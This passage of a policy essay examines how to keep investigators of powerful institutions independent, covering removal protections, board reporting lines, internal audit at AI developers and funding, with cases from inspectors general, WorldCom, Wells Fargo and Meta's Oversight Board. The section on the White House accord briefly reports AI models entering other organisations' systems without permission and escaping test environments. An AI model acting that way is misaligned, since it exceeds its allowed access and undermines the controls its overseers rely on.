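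Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in August 2025, and claimed to have cause. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court let her keep her job while the lawsuit continued. It ruled that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Roberts wrote that a ruling against her would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia.

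The Court treats the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its unusual history, so the ruling won't help most officials. Comparing Cook and Comey is still useful for anyone designing a protected job. Both had a for-cause rule, but Cook stayed in her post during the dispute, while Comey was out of a job and waiting for a judgment. An investigator who had to wait that long would probably lose their evidence, contacts and staff.

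### What Congress did with its powers

Under a notice rule, the president must tell Congress before dismissing an inspector general, but it is up to Congress to protect the inspector general. It can hold hearings, refuse to confirm a successor or withhold money that the president wants. A president who expects such a response may decide against the dismissal.

Congress did little to challenge the dismissals in 2025. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump to ask for the reasons he had left out. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, and 28 colleagues filed a brief in support of the lawsuit. But Trump's party controlled both houses, and the Senate confirmed Mason while the man she replaced was still in court. The Senate could have refused, without a judge's permission, to confirm anyone until Trump supplied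 the missing reasons.

The lawsuit exposed another weakness in the notice rule. The president owes the notice to Congress, so Congress suffers most of the harm when it doesn't arrive, but Congress as a body did not sue. The inspectors general did, and the only harm they could claim for themselves was losing a month in office. A notice rule would be stronger if the investigator could enforce it. For example, the rule could provide that a dismissal without notice has no effect and that the investigator keeps the job and full access until the notice period ends.

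Notice has some use. The protests over Walpin's dismissal got the Senate a proper explanation, even though he still lost his job. A president who wanted to dismiss 17 people lawfully would also have to write 17 detailed explanations, which journalists could check. But this burden is modest, and it falls only on a president who follows the rule.

### Employees of AI developers

Researchers at AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI who might study their employer's power are mostly ordinary employees, and in the United States that usually means they have no protection against removal. Every state except Montana has at-will employment by default, which lets an employer dismiss someone without notice or explanation unless the motive is illegal, such as race or retaliation for reporting a crime. An auditor on an inspector general's staff, by contrast, is usually a civil servant with roughly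 the protection that Comey had.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who has the authority to investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

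Large developers must also set up a channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The rule on proof helps employees most. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

Most research on a developer's own power would fall outside this law. An economist at the company might find that hospitals can't realistically stop using its model, or that conversations with the model shift people towards the company's position on a proposed law. Neither finding involves mass casualties or a violation of the Act, and the economist's job probably has nothing to do with safety incidents. Research on insiders' control over the models is more likely to be covered. An employee who discovers that three colleagues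 could secretly run an unreleased model without safeguards might reasonably see a catastrophic risk, although they would have to explain how it could lead to deaths or damage on that scale.

The law also limits whom employees can report to and still be protected. Its list includes the attorney general but not journalists, academics or outside evaluators. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected illegality to the authorities, but these are of limited use here because much of a developer's power is legal.

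### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, at least two of whom worked on safety. The *Wall Street Journal* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). OpenAI said an internal investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

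Balesni and Korbak, however, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reported. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors" as a result. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working closely with independent safety organisations.

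All three had posted publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The dismissals do not appear to have been punishment for these opinions. OpenAI had put up with them for about three weeks, and neither Balesni's nor Korbak's account of the dismissals depends on them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* also cites a BBC report that safety concerns were not the reason.

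Both accounts connect the dismissals to information that went to outsiders, but they disagree about whether the employees did anything wrong. An outsider can't judge that without seeing the messages and the company's rules. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such information, because details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and evaluators can get what they need under a confidentiality agreement. But OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the penalty, so its finding deserves about as much trust as any other self-investigation that the employer fully controls.

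Senate Bill 53 would probably not have settled the matter, because outside evaluators are not on its list of protected recipients. The employees would have had a stronger claim if they had taken a qualifying concern to the attorney general.

The consequences may be more serious than the loss of three researchers. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's. These evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. If employees were afraid to talk to them, they would be as poorly informed as the Oversight Board was about cross-check. A developer could reduce this problem by stating that any employee may disclose concerns to its evaluators and requiring the evaluators to keep the details confidential, so that talking to them would not count as leaking.

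### What an AI developer could put in a contract

*Slaughter* limits Congress's power to restrict a president's control of the executive branch, but it doesn't stop a company from restricting its own chief executive. A developer can therefore offer its chief investigator much better protection than an inspector general has, such as a single term of five or six years with dismissal only for listed causes.

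Meta has already accepted something similar. Under the Oversight Board's charter, members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for their decisions about content. The terms are renewable, which is a weakness, but Meta's executives can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling. Corporate internal audit has a more modest version in the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, which give the board rather than management the final word on appointing and removing the head of internal audit.

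A for-cause clause would not be enough. Almost any list of causes would include mishandling sensitive information, and research on a company's own power consists largely of sensitive information. A chief executive who wanted to remove an investigator could probably find an email that broke some rule. The contract would have to give the decision to dismiss to someone outside management, such as an arbitrator both sides had agreed on in advance, and let the investigator respond first.

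It should also settle what happens before the arbitrator decides. A company that suspects its investigator of leaking a model's weaknesses can't reasonably leave that person with full access for months. It could suspend the investigator's access but continue full pay, require a decision within 30 days and let a deputy continue the inquiry. If the arbitrator found no cause for dismissal, the investigator would return to the job.

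Managers could fairly object that a protected investigator might be bad at the job, so the list of causes for dismissal could include poor work, provided that outside experts judged it. Only the head of the unit and perhaps one or two senior researchers would need this protection. The head could then hire and dismiss the rest of the staff, as inspectors general do, so that executives would not control the jobs of the junior researchers who study them. Embedded evaluators need a comparable clause, because a developer that can cancel their contract without giving a reason has the same power over them as an employer has over at-will staff.

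## Whom the investigator reports to

Even if the chief executive can't dismiss an investigator, the chief executive may be the only person who reads the investigator's reports. The reporting line determines whether a finding reaches someone with the power to act on it and no reason to bury it. Inspectors general can take a finding to Congress, while internal affairs units usually report to the police chief. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions, and no Meta executive supervises it. Internal audit's reporting arrangement is the most carefully specified, and AI developers could copy it fairly easily because they already have boards of directors.

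### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide risk control using the three lines model. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and operate its controls. At an AI developer, it would include the engineers who train a model and decide who can use it before release. The second line is the risk, compliance and security staff, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions, but still work for management. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

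Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that boards need internal audit because outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, so they may hear only what the executives think they want to hear. He says the chief risk officer should tell the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor should tell it how far to trust those estimates, since the method behind them may be flawed.

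A chief auditor usually has two superiors. The board or its audit committee approves the audit plan, receives the findings and decides whether the auditor keeps the job. Auditors call this functional reporting. An executive, preferably the chief executive, handles administration, such as expenses and leave. Reporting to an executive on these matters is often harmless, but the auditor may see the executive every week and the committee only a few times a year, so the auditor can easily come to treat the executive as the real boss. The finance chief is a particularly bad choice for this role, because much of what internal audit checks is the finance chief's own work.

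Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move would bring them closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work, and some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at identifying risks in new models. The team seems to belong to the second line, so nobody would expect it to have an auditor's independence. Still, if one of its members wanted to study Google's influence on governments, their superiors would be colleagues of the lobbyists.

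### What the rules require

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is mainly about outside auditors. The audit committee appoints them, sets their pay and oversees their work, and they report directly to it. Committee members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. They must set up a way for employees to anonymously raise concerns about accounting or auditing, and they can hire their own lawyers at the company's expense. Internal auditors benefit indirectly, because the Act lets them approach directors who don't work for management.

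The New York Stock Exchange went further. Since 2003 it has required nearly every listed company to have an internal audit function, which an outside firm can provide, and has required the audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule for its own listed companies in 2013 but withdrew it within months after companies complained about the cost. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all trade on Nasdaq. Companies of their size normally have internal auditors anyway, but Nasdaq doesn't require them to.

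The Institute of Internal Auditors' current standards, in effect since 9 January 2025, require a direct reporting line between the chief auditor and the board. At least once a year, the chief auditor must confirm to the board that the audit unit is independent and report any incident that may have compromised that independence. An outside assessor must also review the unit at least every five years. These are a profession's rules for its members, so a company that ignores them usually breaks no law.

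### WorldCom and Wells Fargo

At WorldCom, a telephone company in Mississippi, Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit and reported for most purposes to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief. Her unit worked mostly on operational efficiency and left the accounts largely to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. In March 2002 a manager complained to her that Sullivan had taken $400 million from his division's reserves to improve the company's results. Andersen told Cooper it saw no problem, so she went to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee. Sullivan backed down, but told her not to interfere in that division again.

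In May, Cooper's team began examining the company's capital spending. It discovered that WorldCom had recorded as investments billions of dollars in fees for using other companies' networks. An ordinary expense reduces profit in full right away, but the cost of an investment is spread over several years, so this made the company look far more profitable than it was. The auditors worked partly at night and copied their files in case someone destroyed the evidence. On 11 June, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until the third quarter. She refused and went back to Bobbitt. The audit committee heard both sides on 20 June. Five days later, the company dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had misstated more than $3.8 billion in expenses. It filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, in what was then the largest such case in US history. The estimate of the fraud eventually rose to about $11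 billion.

Cooper's reporting line to the audit committee let her get past Sullivan, but only because she was willing to defy him even though he controlled her daily work. The committee had been fairly inattentive. Investigators appointed by WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that the committee had met for as little as three to five hours a year. Reporting to the board also didn't help Cooper find the fraud earlier, because her unit had mostly been looking at other things.

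Unlike Cooper, David Julian, the chief auditor of the bank Wells Fargo, reported to the board's audit committee on substance and to the chief executive only on administration. Meanwhile, branch employees under pressure to meet sales targets were opening accounts that customers had not requested. The *Los Angeles Times* described that pressure in December 2013. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices, and it later estimated that employees might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

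Julian's auditors had examined the controls on sales practices. The bank's independent directors reported in April 2017 that the auditors had generally judged these controls effective, but had not tried to find the root cause of the misconduct. The auditors checked how well the bank detected employees who cheated. If they had asked why so many employees were cheating, they would probably have traced it to the sales targets and the executives who set them.

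The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, charged Julian in January 2020 with failing to plan audits that would have uncovered the problem and failing to warn the board. It originally sought $2 million from him. After a long hearing, an administrative judge recommended $7 million, and the acting comptroller imposed that penalty in January 2025. He also ordered Paul McLinko, the audit director responsible for the retail bank, to pay $1.5 million. Both men had contested the charges, and the regulator set these penalties itself, before any appeal to a court.

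Some of this may be hindsight, since the regulator acknowledged in 2017 that it had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had not followed them up properly. But Julian had more staff inside the bank and a clear duty to tell the board. His case suggests that a good reporting line is of little use if the auditor has nothing alarming to report.

### Pressure on chief auditors

An auditor may have nothing alarming to report because an executive has already told them what to leave out or where not to look. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), a study for the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation, Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief auditors in North America. Some 55% said someone had told them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and about 49% said someone had told them to stay out of an area they considered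 high-risk.

These figures may overstate the problem, because answering the survey was voluntary and auditors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. "At least once" could also mean a single incident in a long career, and the auditor may have refused. But even if the true shares were half as large, the problem would be common, and most of these auditors presumably reported to a board, at least formally. They might hesitate to tell the board, because they would have to accuse an executive whose cooperation they needed for the next audit.

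### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that AI developers should adopt internal audit because it is standard practice in other industries and developers have no good reason to skip it. When he wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit unit, although he was relying on public information.

He mainly argues that somebody should check whether a developer manages risk effectively. The people who test a model for dangerous capabilities are often the people who built it, and they have good reason to want it released. An internal auditor could attend the meetings where they discuss the results and challenge a convenient interpretation. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, which is its policy for handling catastrophic risks. In several frameworks, companies promised to pause development if safeguards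 were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the employees who decide whether the safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are.

Schuett also thinks internal audit would give boards better information. He cites the OpenAI directors' dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett admits it's difficult to know whether internal auditors would have changed anything.

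Worried employees could also take their concerns to auditors, who are more independent than a line manager, without sending secrets outside the company. This might have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, if they trusted the auditors.

Internal audit has considerable drawbacks. Auditors would annoy busy researchers and might delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor who had found flaws in its methods might have added weeks or months. Senior managers also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. Very few people understand both auditing and AI. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to invest in auditors in the first place.

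Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, take up the practical questions that Schuett left open. Their first question is what the auditors should examine, and they compare three levels:

| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities and the reliability of safeguards | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | High, because it needs scarce specialists and can hold up releases |
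| System | Access to unreleased models, activity logs, monitoring and protection against theft | More slowly | Medium, because ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, who can override them and how concerns reach the board | Slowest | Low, because established methods exist |

This comparison is encouraging for one part of the research on a developer's own power. A board that wants to know how many employees could secretly run the strongest unreleased model without safeguards is asking a system-level question, and IT auditors already know how to examine access rights. Whether the chief executive alone can override a safety decision is a governance-level question, which is even easier to answer. But the company's market position and lobbying don't fit any of the three levels, so a developer could adopt the whole scheme without investigating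 either.

Gomez and colleagues also compare ways to staff the unit. An in-house team poses less security risk than a contractor because fewer outsiders see sensitive information, but it may be less independent. They lean towards a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who tested models once a year might miss two or three of them. More frequent audits would take up more of the developers' time. Auditors who can see code and logs produce better evidence but are a bigger security risk. The paper draws on professional standards and experience elsewhere, not on trials at AI developers, so how large these drawbacks would be is mostly guesswork.

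Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make someone responsible for assuring the board that their management of systemic risks is adequate, but they can choose someone other than an internal auditor. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

Developers' published commitments on internal audit were weak as of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it placed its framework under its existing independent internal audit. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%.

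These scores measure what companies promised in public, which may differ from what they do. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are large listed companies with ordinary audit committees, so a zero probably means that their frameworks don't mention auditors, and perhaps that the auditors don't look at AI risks. The second line also looked weak, as none of the 12 described a central unit that coordinates all its work on AI risk. Anthropic had the clearest equivalent of a chief risk officer, but this official's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first line or the second.

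### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It is voluntary. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

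- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems

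Bank employees would recognise this structure, and the National Law Review notes that it is familiar from other regulated industries. It would be a large change for OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, whose frameworks had promised nothing about internal audit. Microsoft, which had promised the most, did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

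The word "independent" appears in two of the four layers, but the signatories did not define it. The accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, as the National Law Review points out, and doesn't prescribe what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The four layers would allow the head of the internal team to work for the executive in charge of the models. That person would then be in much the same position as Cooper, with a boss who would prefer that they not report to the committee.

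The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways. The last item followed embarrassing disclosures from Anthropic, which reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and from Meta and OpenAI, which reported that models had got out of their test environments. All of these dangers come from the models or from people who misuse them, and the accord doesn't list the companies' own power as a danger. Controls on model behaviour might catch a model that a few insiders had secretly trained to serve them, but those insiders might also be in charge of the controls.

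The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board was weaker. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January to review compliance.

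By early December, none of the six appeared to have announced a new committee for the accord. OpenAI had a safety committee long before it signed. Nvidia created a board committee on 17 November, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Suzanne Nora Johnson?* (2026) says it covers national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Nvidia's design is still worth copying. The company's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, which meets at least quarterly, holds some sessions in private and uses outside experts.

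### How independent the boards are

A reporting line to the board protects an auditor only if the board can stand up to the chief executive. Meta's directors recently tried to stand up to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive. The company wanted to issue a new class of nonvoting shares to raise money for AI and pay employees. Zuckerberg liked the idea but also wanted to sell some of his own shares without losing control. Meta had abandoned a similar plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. The directors thought it would be unfair to other shareholders if he could sell shares and keep all his power, according to a company filing described in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*.

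By early September 2026 the talks were close to collapse, and the three directors in charge of them discussed what they could do if Zuckerberg would not compromise, including resigning. He had repeatedly said he might leave California, where Meta has its headquarters, and he told directors at a dinner that he was about to put his Palo Alto house up for sale. He and the directors reached a compromise soon afterwards. He can sell a limited portion of his shares without losing voting power, and he promised to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, records that his holding companies then approved the new shares in writing with about 56.1% of the votes, so no other shareholder's approval was necessary.

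The directors did win some limits, but they were bargaining with someone who could outvote all the other shareholders at their next election, and resignation was one of the few threats they had. Members of Meta's audit committee count as independent under the stock exchange's rules because they have no job with the company and take no consulting fees from it. The rules don't address their dependence on a controlling shareholder's votes. If Meta's chief auditor reported that Zuckerberg had too much control over the company's models, the committee could support the auditor, but Zuckerberg could eventually replace its members.

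OpenAI's formal arrangement is stronger. Under its October 2025 reorganisation, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to delay a release. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. Stelling and colleagues had already given OpenAI 90% for board oversight of risk, because the committee could demand reports from executives and the board could reverse their decisions.

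The Foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests. At the time of the reorganisation, most of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. It also owned about a quarter of the company, so it had a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth, even if it would spend the money on charity. In November 2023 the directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Any director who receives an unfavourable report about Altman today will presumably consider that when deciding whether to act on it.

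Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined the trust in October 2026. Other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies with a clear oversight body outside its board, and that this body received reports on model capabilities and safeguards. But they gave the company only 25% for the board's own oversight because it had no designated risk committee.

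Reporting unwelcome findings to the Trust has two weaknesses. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That is difficult to organise, but a finding that threatened the company's value might give shareholders a good reason to try. The trustees are also outsiders with other careers, so they depend on the company for information even more than ordinary directors do.

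An investigator of the company's own power could help with the second weakness. The Trust already contributed to the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, so it would be a fairly small step for the Institute's head to report to it regularly. The trustees would approve the research plan, receive the full findings, and meet the researchers several times a year without executives present. An executive would still have to handle the administration. The head of human resources would be a better choice than the policy chief or the general counsel, because the research might examine the company's lobbying or create evidence for a lawsuit. Embedded evaluators could have the same right to meet the trustees without executives.

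OpenAI could use its safety committee in the same way if most of the committee's members didn't sit on the company's board. At Meta, no internal committee would be enough while Zuckerberg controls the votes, and even the boards of the other two companies hold some of the power being investigated. These investigators should therefore also report to someone outside the company, as inspectors general do to Congress. A regulator could receive the findings in confidence at the same time as the board, so that a director who wanted to ignore a report would know someone else had read it.

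## Who pays for the investigation

An investigator who can take a finding to an outside body may still depend on the company for next year's salaries. A chief executive who wouldn't dare dismiss the investigator can leave posts vacant or refuse to pay for an expert, and say the aim is to save money, which is sometimes true.

"Independent funding" can mean three different things:

- Money already handed over. The payer has transferred it and has no legal way to take it back.
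- Money promised. The payer has announced a future payment but can still reduce or cancel it, perhaps at some cost to its reputation.
- A right to future money. The investigator, or someone acting for them, can go to court or another authority if a payment doesn't arrive.

If a funder wants to stop paying after an unwelcome report, only a right to future money gives the investigator much protection. Money already received lasts only until it is spent, and the funder can break a promise to provide more.

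### The Oversight Board's trust

Facebook set up the Oversight Board Trust in October 2019 to keep the Board's money out of the company's accounts. An ordinary trust has someone who puts in the money, trustees who manage it and beneficiaries, as Business Law Today (2019) explains. Facebook instead used a Delaware law that allows a trust to have a purpose in place of beneficiaries, which in this case is to run and pay for the Board.

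Under the trust deed that the Oversight Board (2025) publishes, Meta can't revoke the trust. It can swap the trust's assets for others only if the trustees agree that they are worth the same. Nobody has to contribute more money, with one exception in a part of the deed about liability and indemnity. The Board therefore has the money already handed over, but no general right to more.

Facebook committed the first $130 million in December 2019. Harris (2019), in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, expected the money to last about six years and wrote that Facebook "intends to continue funding" the Board after that. In July 2022, less than three years later, the Oversight Board announced another $150 million, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described as a three-year commitment. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*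 (2025) records another $30 million to cover operations through 2027.

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and the staff expected more layoffs. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions, so the Board would have had less to do even with full funding. On 28 May Carozza announced that Meta had committed enough to secure the Board's operations through 2028. He didn't give the sum, but CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* put it at $13 million.

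Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's move towards automated moderation and its need to save money for AI infrastructure. They don't look like revenge for a particular ruling, but a promise doesn't protect against cuts made for ordinary business reasons either.

### How long the money lasts

The number of years a fund will last is roughly its balance divided by its yearly shortfall. A trust with $60 million that spends $30 million and earns $3 million in interest each year will be empty in a little over two years.

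The funding announcements don't give the Board's yearly costs, but the contributions allow a rough estimate. The first three total $310 million and had to last from 2020 to the end of 2027, or about $39 million a year. CNA describes the 2024 funding as at least $30 million a year for three years, whereas the annual report describes a single contribution of $30 million. Both could be right if the trust planned to spend $30 million a year, mostly out of money it already held.

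Suppose the Board has used up all the earlier money by the end of 2027. Ignoring interest, the new $13 million would then last this long:

| Yearly cost | Basis for the figure | How long $13 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | The 2022 commitment, spread over three years | 3 months |
| $39 million | The average for 2020 to 2027 | 4 months |
| $30 million | The yearly sum reported for 2025 to 2027 | 5 months |
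| $22 million | Facebook's plan in 2019 | 7 months |
| $13 million | The most the Board could spend and still reach the end of 2028 | 12 months |

The top-up will cover 2028 only if the Board shrinks to about a third of its average size or the cuts in 2026 and 2027 leave some of the older money unspent. Both will probably happen to some degree.

The 2026 cut is slightly puzzling, because Meta had supposedly funded that year already. If the money was in the trust, Meta couldn't have reduced it. Either Meta had promised some of the money but not yet paid it, or the trustees had begun to ration what they held because they expected to receive less later.

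Because of the trust, the Board's members learned of the possible end more than two and a half years in advance, and they can keep criticising Meta until then without risking the money already set aside. But near the end of the period they will be hoping for another contribution, much like an investigator whose term is up for renewal.

Meta also has a good deal of influence over the trustees, who approve the Board's yearly budget. It appoints them for two years at first and then for successive three-year terms. It can tell a trustee to resign, with or without cause, in the last six months of any term. It could also do this in the first six months of each successive term, and an amendment of December 2025 seems to have extended that period to twelve months. If so, for half of every three-year term, Meta can tell a trustee to leave a post worth at least $200,000 a year.

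If Meta stopped paying, the trust could create a new body to do similar work for other platforms, which is one option Platformer describes. The deed's purpose is broad enough to allow this. But the deed requires Meta's consent for steps that include forming a company and moving money to another trust, so the Board couldn't easily leave without Meta's agreement.

### Public money for inspectors general

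Congress funds inspectors general and gives the larger offices their own budget lines, so an agency head can't spend their money on something else. Since 2008, the president's budget has also had to show how much each inspector general requested next to how much the president proposes. If an inspector general says the proposed amount would seriously hamper the office's work, the budget must include that comment.

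Congress can still vote for the lower figure, so the inspector general isn't guaranteed a particular sum. But the arrangement moves the decision away from the agency under investigation and makes it hard for the agency to quietly underfund its inspector general. A company could copy this arrangement at almost no cost.

The separate budget lines didn't cover everything the offices relied on. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which Congress established in 2008, trains the offices' staff, supports whistleblower hotlines, oversees inspectors general's conduct and hosts many of their websites. In late September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's executive office, told the council that it would not release the council's money for the new financial year. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog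 agency loses funds* quotes a letter in which Tammy Hull, the council's acting chair, told Congress that the council had money in an account that doesn't expire. The OMB's decision was therefore not a result of the government shutdown that began on 1 October for want of a budget.

According to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*, an OMB spokesperson publicly explained the funding halt by saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". The accusation covered dozens of officials at once, much like the White House's explanation for the dismissals of January 2025.

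Within days, at least 15 oversight websites went down. *Watchdog websites go dark as White House cuts funds* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that at many agencies the public could no longer read investigations or file whistleblower complaints. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two senior House Democrats, wrote that 28 inspector general offices relied on the council's infrastructure. OMB had interfered with all of them without changing their individual budgets.

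Members of both parties objected. Collins and Grassley (2025), two Republican senators, asked OMB to explain the decision and reverse it promptly. Garcia and Raskin called the withholding illegal. Their argument was reasonable, since the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 generally doesn't let a president withhold money merely because he dislikes what it pays for. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to fund operations only until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who had also demanded the money, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Trump Administration Restores Vital Whistleblower Resources After Pressure From Cantwell* that the episode had made it harder for whistleblowers to raise concerns confidentially.

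The council had a stronger claim to its money than the Oversight Board has to Meta's, but it fared worse in the short run. The money existed, but the executive branch, which inspectors general investigate, controlled its release. The Board's trustees can pay its staff next month even if Meta dislikes the Board's latest decision. Enforcing a legal right to money takes time, so an investigator also needs some cash that the organization under investigation can't freeze.

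### Who pays the people who test AI models

Outside assessors of AI have much less secure funding than either body. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, and the same few organisations appear repeatedly across developers. In some cases a developer helps to fund the organisation that evaluates its models.

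The study also finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplies the money, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This may be because few people are willing to pay for a young and specialised field, so it doesn't establish that the funders influence the results. But an evaluator who loses one of these funders may have trouble finding another. The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it can miss the payments that someone would prefer to hide.

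AI developers usually choose their own assessors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between developers and assessors, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. Legislation may not change this much. Under Illinois' SB 315, the audited company still hires the auditor, since the law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with it (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

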